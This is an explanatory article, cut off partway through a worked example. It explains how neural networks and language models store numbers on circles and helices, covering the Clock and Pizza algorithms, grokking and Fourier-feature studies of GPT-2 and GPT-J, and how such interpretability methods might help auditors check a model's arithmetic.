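# Circular and helical number encodings in neural networks, and whether they help auditors check numerical reasoning

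## What does it mean to store a number on a circle or a helix?

Circular and helical number encodings are patterns that neural networks develop during training to represent numbers internally. The network stores a number as a few angles, roughly as a clock shows the time by the angles of its hands. Researchers have found these encodings in small networks that learned a single arithmetic task and in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where they appear for integers, weekdays and months. Some of these networks add two numbers by combining their angles. Knowing how a network adds might help people tell when it adds wrongly, which matters to anyone who must vouch for a figure that a language model produced, such as a line in a company's accounts, a drug dose or a constant in a program.

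### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Different models split numbers in different ways. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, while Google's Gemma 2 9B (2024) splits a number into its digits (Kantamneni and Tegmark, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025). Among commercial models from 2025, Bie, Dick and colleagues found in *AI-rithmetic* (2026) that GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so that 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Claude Opus 4.1 appears to do much the same, and Gemini 2.5 appears to take one digit at a time. Much of the research on number circles uses only numbers that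 fit in one token.

The model turns each token into a long list of values (4,096 of them in GPT-J, an open model from 2021) and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes two updates and adds them on:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

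Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. The term a_ℓ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m_ℓ comes from a multilayer perceptron, a block of simple units (neurons) that works on each token separately. Researchers call the running total at a token its residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can examine what each component contributed to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this property as central to the study of these networks. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token.

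A list of 4,096 values is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Any two perpendicular directions in that space define a plane, and every activation can be projected onto it. If the projected activations for the numbers 0 to 99 form a ring, in order of their last digit, then the network has stored the last digit on a circle.

### The number 17 on four circles

The last digit of a number is the remainder that division by 10 leaves. More generally, the residue of n for a period T, which mathematicians write n mod T, is the remainder that division by T leaves, and the period is the step after which the residues start again: 7, 17 and 27 all have residue 7 for period 10. To put the residues on a circle, give each an equal share of the full turn. The number n then sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, and its two coordinates on the sheet are

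cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T)

where 2π is a full turn in radians. A pair of directions in activation space that carries these two coordinates is a Fourier feature with period T. Kantamneni and Tegmark settled on periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit a base-10 number system. On those circles 17 and two other numbers have these residues and angles:

| Period | 17 | 18 | 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, at 180° | 0, at 0° | 1, at 180° |
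| 5 | 2, at 144° | 3, at 216° | 2, at 144° |
| 10 | 7, at 252° | 8, at 288° | 7, at 252° |
| 100 | 17, at 61.2° | 18, at 64.8° | 37, at 133.2° |

On the 100-circle, 17 and 18 lie only 3.6° apart. If each circle has radius 1, the gap between them is about 0.06, and a little noise would make them hard to tell apart. On the 2-circle they lie opposite each other with a gap of 2, about 32 times as wide. But 17 and 37 differ by 20, which is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10, so they coincide on all three small circles and only the 100-circle separates them. The small circles determine the last digit, and the large one places the number in roughly the right part of the range.

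Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, also uses 17 as its example in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. It suspects that networks keep the small circles because the large one is imprecise, but considers the question open. The 10-circle strictly adds no information to the 2-circle and the 5-circle. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that this kind of redundancy protects the network against its own noise, as an error-correcting code would.

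### From circles to a helix

All four circles return to their start at 100, so 17 and 117 have the same angle on every one of them. A component that simply grows with the number tells them apart. Put one circle and one such straight line together and the numbers wind upwards like the turns of a spring, which is an ordinary helix. When several circles share the line, the result is what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix:

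B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T_k), sin(2πa/T_k)]

With k circles the list has 2k + 1 entries, so four circles give nine. For the number 17:

B(17) = [17, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.48, 0.88]

The third value is 0 because the sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number. The "2-circle" therefore consists of two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. A matrix C then maps the nine values into the activation space, so that the activation for a is approximately C times B(a). Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted C to three open models released between 2021 and 2024. They point out that ordinary decimal digits are also a generalized helix, with periods 10, 100 and so on.

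### How researchers find such shapes

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. When Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99, the position along the first direction increased almost linearly with the number. When they included numbers up to 360, the line broke sharply at 100. GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different region of the activation space, so a shape found for small numbers may not hold for larger ones.

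This analysis ignores the order of the numbers. The Fourier transform depends on it. Line the vectors up along the number axis, from e(0) to e(N − 1), and compute for each frequency ν

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

If something in the vectors repeats every T numbers, the squared length of F_ν has a peak at ν = 1/T. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this a Fourier spike at period T. Whether a spike appears can depend on how many numbers are analyzed. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a period-2 spike with 360 numbers but not with 361, because an odd count doesn't include a frequency of exactly 1/2.

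A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from another model's activations. To read the last digit, a probe can pick one of ten classes. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, instead fitted probes to the circles. For the prompt 8+5=, they trained one linear function of the activation to return sin(2π·13/T) and another to return cos(2π·13/T). The two outputs give an angle, which gives the sum modulo T.

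A network can have a strong periodic signal even when a linear probe can't read the remainder from it. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, and found a stronger period-10 signal in it than in a transformer of similar size. Yet a linear probe read n mod 10 from the LSTM no better than chance, because the numbers that shared a last digit were too scattered to form separate groups.

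A probe can also succeed when the network doesn't store the quantity, because a flexible probe may compute it from other information. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes and a control in which researchers train the same probe on random labels. Only the amount by which the probe outperforms this control counts as evidence that the network stores the quantity.

### Present, or used?

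All of these observational methods can show that an activation contains information, but later layers may not use it. It may, for example, be left over from an earlier step. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses. To learn whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change an activation while the model runs and see what happens to the output.

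Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with an activation from another. For example, the prompts 17+25= and 31+25= have the answers 42 and 56. One can run the model on 17+25=, save the activation at the token 17 in some layer, and then use it to overwrite the activation at the token 31 in the same layer while the model runs on 31+25=. If the logit for 42 rises, the saved activation carried information about 17 that the model uses in the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured the effect of their patches by this change in the logit. They also patched in the helix formula's approximation of the saved activation, which tests the formula. If the approximation changes the logit about as much as the original does, the formula captures most of the information that matters for the sum.

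Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two experiments by the direction of the patch. Patching an activation from the run with the desired answer into the other run tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching the opposite way tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it. An activation can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if two components are each sufficient on their own, corrupting only one of them doesn't change the behaviour.

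Ablation removes information and puts nothing specific in its place. The crude version sets an activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs. A finer version deletes a single direction w from the activation h and leaves the rest alone:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model's sums go wrong after the deletion, it was relying on w or on something else the deletion damaged. If the sums stay right, we can conclude little, because other components may have compensated for the deletion. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a case in which such backups restored about 70% of the lost effect.

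Steering pushes the activation in a chosen direction, h̃ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. When a number is stored on a circle, steering rotates the activation to a different angle. In one example, Feucht and colleagues ask Llama 3.1 8B which month comes four months after March. March is month 3, so the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Steering then sets the model's circles to the angles for 6, which on the 10-circle means going from 252° back to 216°. If the model uses these circles, it should answer June. Across many prompts, the answers moved towards the chosen targets. But Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, and they take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override the later layers.

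Tests like these can show that the obvious interpretation of a picture is wrong. Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a ring, but Feucht and colleagues found that it adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum to a month, rather than counting forward around the ring. Models can also differ in how much they rely on circular encodings. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) identified a set of 22 directions in Gemma 4 12B, a 2026 model, that largely controls the answer to a sum. The 11 directions within that set that best matched Fourier features recovered only 23% of the effect on the answer, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. Someone who looked only for the number circles found in Llama would miss most of what affects the answer in Gemma.

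### Three things an auditor might want

An auditor, meaning anyone who has to decide whether to rely on a model's figures, could use this knowledge for quite different purposes.

An auditor may want to predict which inputs a model will get wrong before anyone relies on its answers. Testing the model is sometimes enough. Bie and colleagues gave commercial models pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and found that GPT-5 added more accurately when the length was a multiple of three, which fits its three-digit tokens. To be useful here, a prediction based on the model's internal mechanism would have to improve on patterns found by testing.

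The auditor may instead want to detect a wrong answer as the model gives it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes a detector made of two probes, one trained to predict the model's output and the other to predict the correct answer. A disagreement between them signals an error. The information has to be present for this to work, but it hardly matters whether the model uses it, as long as the correlation still holds on the inputs the auditor cares about.

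Proving that every answer in some range is correct is much harder. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method called compact proofs. A verifier program takes the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a worst-case lower bound on accuracy. A more faithful explanation allows a tighter bound and a proof that takes less compute. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports such bounds for one-layer networks whose only task was to pick the largest of several numbers. Such a proof has to account for everything in the network that could affect the answer, including anything outside the circles. A bound below 100% still doesn't prove that every answer is correct. For the 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99, a guarantee of 99.9% accuracy allows up to ten wrong answers and doesn't show which ones they are.

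## How do small networks learn modular addition with circles?

Modular addition is addition followed by taking the remainder, so 5 + 4 mod 7 is 2. Researchers have studied small networks trained on this task in more detail than almost any others. Each number from 0 to p − 1, where p is the modulus, is a separate symbol. The symbols carry no information about digits or order, so the network has to learn from the equations that 5 comes after 4. The founding experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and work from 2025 and 2026 has revised the account of how networks get from the circles to the answer.

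### Sudden late generalization

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of all the division problems modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 training steps, it got nearly all the training problems right. It showed very little progress on the unseen problems until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to reach near-perfect accuracy on them. They named this delayed jump grokking, and also saw it on modular addition and several other operations.

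Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all of a network's weights, more than halved the data the network needed on one task, compared with most of the other settings the researchers tried. Their pictures of the output layer for modular addition also gave an early glimpse of the circle. When they drew lines joining each number to the one 8 above it, the lines formed a ring.

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and applied principal component analysis to its embeddings, the vectors that the network looks up for each symbol before its first layer. The analysis showed no structure while the network was only memorizing, but when accuracy on unseen sums became perfect, the embeddings lay on a circle.

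When number embeddings are arranged regularly, each sum a network memorizes can help it get many others right. A simpler network for ordinary addition, which adds the two embeddings and passes the total to a decoder, shows why. In a regular arrangement, the embeddings of 6 and 8 can have the same total as those of 5 and 9. Once the decoder has learned that 6 + 8 = 14, it also gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it, because it receives the same input.

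The delay before generalization depends on the training settings. With enough dropout, which switches off random units during training, the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps, without grokking. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) shows that grokking can also be produced on images, language and molecules.

### The network that Nanda and colleagues took apart

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. Their modulus was 113, and the input had the form "a b =". The one-layer transformer had four attention heads, activations of 128 values and 512 neurons in its multilayer perceptron. The neurons were ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted these quickly and generalized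 to the rest after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

A circle with frequency k places the number n at an angle of 2πkn/p, so the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round it k times and the period T is p/k. For p = 113 there are 56 different frequencies, because k and 113 − k give the same circle run in opposite directions. A Fourier transform showed that only six were noticeably present in the embeddings. The later parts of the network made significant use of five, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

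### The Clock algorithm, step by step

The algorithm they found is now known as the Clock algorithm. Write w for 2πk/p. The embedding first turns a and b into points on a circle:

(cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb)

For 5 + 4 mod 7 with k = 1, one step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43).

The network then has to add the angles, but it only has the coordinates. The angle-sum identities do the job with multiplication:

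cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

In the example, the results are −0.22 and 0.97, the coordinates of the point at 102.9°. That is two steps of 51.4°, so the point represents 2. The calculation removes the full turn automatically, because 462.9° and 102.9° are the same position on a circle.

A network built mostly from weighted sums has difficulty multiplying two inputs. Attention helps because it multiplies information from earlier tokens by weights that depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads approximately formed such products, each at a single frequency. The other two mainly amplified the embeddings.

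To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c a score:

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc

For a given c, cos wc and sin wc are constants, which the output weights can store. This step therefore needs only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. Finally, the network adds up the scores from all its frequencies. For 5 + 4 mod 7 they are:

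| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With only the frequency k = 1, the right answer scores just 0.38 higher than its neighbours. With all three frequencies, it scores at least 3.5 higher than every other answer, because each wrong answer scores well on one circle and badly on the others.

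A single circle works much less well when the modulus is larger. For p = 113, the right answer scores only about 0.0015 higher than the closest wrong answer. On the circle with frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 on the circle with frequency 35, so adding the two waves removes the ambiguity.

### Evidence from ablations

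Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights and activations. A weighted sum of the five waves cos w(a+b−c) explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, which explained over 85% of the neuron's variance. When the researchers replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with the values from these formulas, accuracy did not change.

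They also deleted parts of the computation and measured the loss, which falls as the network gives the right answers more probability. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss markedly, but removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. In the neurons' outputs, keeping only the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines halved the loss. Deleting those ten directions raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

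These tests show that the five frequencies are both necessary and sufficient for the network to add. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, gave similar results, with three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks, so an auditor would have to find them separately for each one.

### Watching the mechanism form

The same deletions can track a network during training. Restricted loss measures how well the network does when researchers keep only the key frequencies in its logits. Excluded loss measures how well it does on the training sums when they remove those frequencies. The two progress measures divide training into three phases:

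- Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorizes. Excluded loss falls along with ordinary training loss, so the network isn't yet relying on the key frequencies.
- From about 1,400 to 9,400, the circuit forms. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, but accuracy on unseen sums barely moves.
- From about 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removes what remains of the memorized solution. Only now does the loss on unseen sums drop suddenly.

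Testing only the network's answers at epoch 9,000 would have shown that it failed on new sums, but not that most of the mechanism for adding them was already in place. The measures have a practical weakness, though, because Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network and had no general way to predict when accuracy on new sums would jump.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that circular embeddings don't guarantee the Clock algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and another with attention weights fixed at a constant. The second model couldn't use attention to multiply a by b, but it still learned to add.

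Instead of adding angles, this network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The first factor depends on the difference between a and b, and it determines how far the midpoint lies from the centre. The second gives a direction that depends only on their sum.

On the circle with k = 1 for modulus 7, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies at 231.4°, 0.90 from the centre. The midpoint of 3 and 6, whose sum also leaves remainder 2, lies in the same direction but only 0.22 from the centre. The midpoint for 1 + 1 lies in the opposite direction, at 51.4°. The midpoints of all pairs with the answer 2 lie on one line through the centre. The region closer to that line than to any other answer's line consists of two opposite slices, which give Pizza its name.

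To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle of the midpoint. Absolute values are enough for this, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value. The resulting scores differ from those of the Clock algorithm by one factor:

Clock: cos w(a+b−c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

That factor is the Pizza algorithm's main weakness. On the single circle for modulus 7, the right answer scores 0.34 higher than its neighbour for 5 + 4 but only 0.08 higher for 3 + 6. The Clock algorithm's margin is 0.38 for both. If two numbers lie exactly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which carries no information about their sum. On a 12-hour dial, 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 all have this midpoint, so the algorithm couldn't tell them apart even though their answers differ.

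### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into tests. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how small changes to the embeddings of a and b affect an answer's logit. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the effects match. They generally differ in the Clock algorithm, which multiplies the inputs together.

Distance irrelevance measures whether the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b. It compares the spread of that logit among pairs with the same difference to its spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference determines the logit, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. A third test, circle isolation, keeps only some of the circles in the embeddings.

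| Test | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers kept only one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. But the intact network made no errors, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are not nearly opposite on another. It had also formed three extra circles on which the difficult pairs lie close together, although these contributed little to the final answers.

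As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored normal attention, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later. Some networks may have used a mixture of the two.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy had embeddings that met the strict criterion for circles. Among those with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged their numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later. An auditor who looked only for circles would have no explanation for how most of the networks add.

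### Is it really one algorithm?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the division into Clock and Pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They re-examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouping the neurons by frequency and looking at each group's inputs before the ReLU. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, these inputs formed a filled disc, the shape produced by adding pairs of points on a circle. Two dimensions explained over 99% of their variance. The neurons of both networks were also most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as a sign of Pizza.

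Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They found that in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, the neurons' inputs formed a different shape, a torus, which keeps a and b on separate circles.

Most of what Nanda and colleagues measured still stands. They found waves in a + b in the neurons' outputs and in the logits, while the disc describes the neurons' inputs. Both descriptions can be true if the ReLU neurons do most of the multiplying that the Clock account attributes to attention. If so, both kinds of network do worse on pairs of numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on the circle.

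*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more abstract description that covers both. It builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders for small moduli with no common factor determine its remainder for their product. For example, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, but on a circle with frequency 14, the numbers 0, 8, 16 and 105 lie close together and behave almost like numbers with the same remainder. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each neuron responds to one group that contains the answer, and the answer is the number that the groups for different frequencies have in common.

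The account also predicts how many circles a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random for a modulus n, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a probability of 50% and six for 90%. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained used three to five. The number needed grows with the logarithm of n, so 13 are enough for 90% even when n is a million. McCracken and colleagues confirmed logarithmic growth in trained networks, for both prime and composite moduli. They don't know how many neurons each frequency requires.

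### Why training finds circles

None of this explains why training produces circles rather than another solution that fits the same data. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof for a simplified case. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, on the input where that gap is smallest. With very light regularization, the margin of the best solution to the training problem approaches the largest possible for a given total size of the weights.

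Their network has a single hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Squaring helps because (u + v)² contains the product 2uv, which the angle-sum identities require. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, then in every solution with the maximum margin, each neuron uses exactly one frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Other weights can fit all the data without this structure, but their margin is smaller.

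The first property matches what Nanda and colleagues saw in most of their neurons, but the second doesn't, since their network used five of the 56 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs do learn all the frequencies, but that adding either trainable embeddings or another hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. They could not explain why.

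Two theoretical papers from 2026 analyze the training process. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the statistics of the training data. In modular addition, these amount to shifts around a cycle, which the Fourier transform separates into independent waves. Gradient training therefore acts on each frequency almost separately. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains which frequencies survive by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which frequencies compete within a neuron and the random starting weights give some of them an advantage.

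The task alone doesn't force each neuron to settle on one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own need not do so. The proof by Morwani and colleagues still holds, since it assumes a wide network. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes an explanation for the delay in which the output layer fits the training sums quickly while the embeddings organize more slowly. Weight decay keeps the output layer from simply memorizing, which gives the circles time to form.

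### What is now agreed, and a test from October 2026

Researchers now largely agree that networks with circular embeddings place numbers on a few circles, and that their logits are close to a sum of cosines that peaks at the right answer. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similarly small set of frequencies in recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. Researchers disagree about how networks combine a and b between the embeddings and the logits.

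In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) tested the part of the explanation that researchers agree on in many networks. They used almost the same transformer as Nanda and colleagues, also with modulus 113, but taught it arithmetic in two artificial "languages" that shared no symbols. They analyzed 20 networks for each of five training conditions, which used different combinations of addition, subtraction and taking the larger number.

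For addition and subtraction, they picked the five strongest frequencies in the neurons' outputs. They then ran all 12,769 pairs twice, once keeping only these five components and the average activation, and once removing the five components. With only the five kept, mean accuracy was between 94.1% and 100%, depending on the condition and task. Removing them cut accuracy by 98.7 to 99.6 percentage points on average, and by at least 96.1 points in every network.

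This is strong evidence that such networks depend on a few Fourier features, but it can't distinguish Clock from Pizza, since both produce waves in a + b. The selection of networks also matters, because Riemenschneider and Frank analyzed only those that got at least 98% of unseen problems right in every task and language. For addition combined with taking the larger number, they needed 72 training runs to find 20 such networks.

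Their analysis also suggests why the frequencies vary between networks. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant keeps all the equations of addition modulo 113 true, so no frequency is better than another for a network that sees only arbitrary symbols. Even within one network trained only on addition, the same number pointed in unrelated directions in the two languages, although their answers used nearly the same set of directions. A probe trained on one language could therefore give wrong readings on the other.

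The networks that had also learned to take the larger number scored lowest with only the five frequencies, at 94.1%, getting an average of about 750 of the 12,769 sums wrong. The same networks got 99.5% right when intact. A formal guarantee for such a network would therefore also have to account for what the five frequencies leave out.

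## How do language models represent ordinary numbers and add them?

A network that adds modulo 100 should answer 30 to 60 + 70, but a language model has to answer 130, so it needs the size of the sum as well as its remainders. A language model also learns to add mostly from ordinary text rather than from a table of equations. Despite these differences, researchers have found that language models represent numbers with waves much like those in small networks, with periods that suit decimal numbers.

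### First evidence from GPT-2-XL

The first detailed evidence came from GPT-2-XL, a now very old model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the model (trained the finished model further) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". Both numbers were at most 260, so every answer was a single token. The model then got 99.74% of new questions right.

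Zhou and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to convert the activation after every layer, rather than only the last, into scores for the possible answers. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the highest-scoring number was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. The model seemed to estimate the sum first and refine the estimate later.

Zhou and colleagues then converted what each block adds to the residual stream into scores for each number. For 15 + 93 = 108, some blocks raised the scores of all numbers close to 108, which they call approximation. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a given number, which they call classification. For example, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and attention in layer 40 raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainders as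 108 when divided by 5 and 10.

Fourier transforms of both the number embeddings and the scores had spikes at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with a period of 2.5 completes exactly two turns every five numbers, so its value at a whole number depends only on the remainder after dividing by 5. Waves with much longer periods, up to 520, encoded the rough size of the answer.

To test whether the model needs these waves, the researchers deleted either the long or the short ones, with the dividing line just above period 10. The model's accuracy depended on where they made the deletion:

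| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLPs therefore do most of the approximation. Attention does more of the classification than the MLPs do, but the MLPs contribute, since removing the short waves from both hurts performance far more than removing them from attention alone. The errors fit this explanation. Removing the long waves from the MLPs produced errors such as 10, 50 or 100 but left the last digit correct, while removing the short waves from attention produced only errors smaller than 6.

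The short waves came from pretraining, the initial training on general text. They did not appear when Zhou and colleagues trained the same network from random weights on the addition questions alone. That network reached 94.44% accuracy, with every answer within 2 of the correct one. A smaller version of GPT-2 reached 53.95% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when it was given the pretrained embeddings and everything else was left random. The pretrained embeddings clearly help, but the experiment doesn't show whether the waves or something else in the embeddings caused the improvement.

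Researchers have since looked for the pattern in many more models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found the waves of different model families so similar that their number representations were broadly interchangeable. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports near-perfect decoding of numbers from the embeddings of several open models, though OLMo 2 32B deviates from the pattern. Fu and colleagues found the spikes at 2, 5 and 10 even in classical word embeddings, which are lists of vectors and don't compute anything. The spikes in GPT-2-XL are therefore weaker evidence of how it adds than the deletions, which changed its answers.

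### A helix in three larger models

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without fine-tuning them on arithmetic, on all 10,000 sums a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%, and all three were less accurate on larger numbers. The models did much better when a short instruction, such as "Output ONLY a number", came before the sum.

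The generalized helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 describes each number by nine values. To fit it, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced each activation at the token a to its first 100 principal components. They then used linear regression to find the matrix that best maps the nine values onto those components. The matrix has 900 entries, so overfitting was a reasonable concern.

The main test was to patch in the formula's approximation of the first number's activation and measure how much the logit of the corresponding answer rose. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with the activation's first nine principal components, the circles without the straight line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the effect of each in GPT-J as a percentage of the effect of the real activation, for addition and five other tasks. Each effect is an average over many prompts at the layer where it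 was largest:

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix came closer to the real activation than the principal components did, even though the principal components come from the activation itself. The circles alone did nearly as well as the helix, so the straight line adds little in this test. For computing *a* mod 2, the real activation had a small effect, and three of the approximations had a larger one.

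Several controls suggest that the result isn't due to overfitting. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%, it still outperformed the principal components. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, patching in the fitted helix had no meaningful effect. The formula also worked for the second number, b. Deleting the helix directions from the activation did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation, so GPT-J's addition depends on them.

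Among the other tasks, the helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the simple equation. On integer division it did no better than the polynomial. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations may contain further structure that these tasks use. Their patching experiments included only problems that the model answered correctly, so the results describe how the model adds when it succeeds. For GPT-J, this restriction excludes about a fifth of the sums.

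### 37 + 45, circle by circle

To add 37 and 45 with such a code, a model has to add two angles on each circle and ignore any full turn:

| Period | 37 | 45 | Sum of the angles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, at 180° | 1, at 180° | 360°, the same as 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 2, at 144° | 0, at 0° | 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 7, at 252° | 5, at 180° | 432°, the same as 72° | 2 |
| 100 | 37, at 133.2° | 45, at 162° | 295.2° | 82 |

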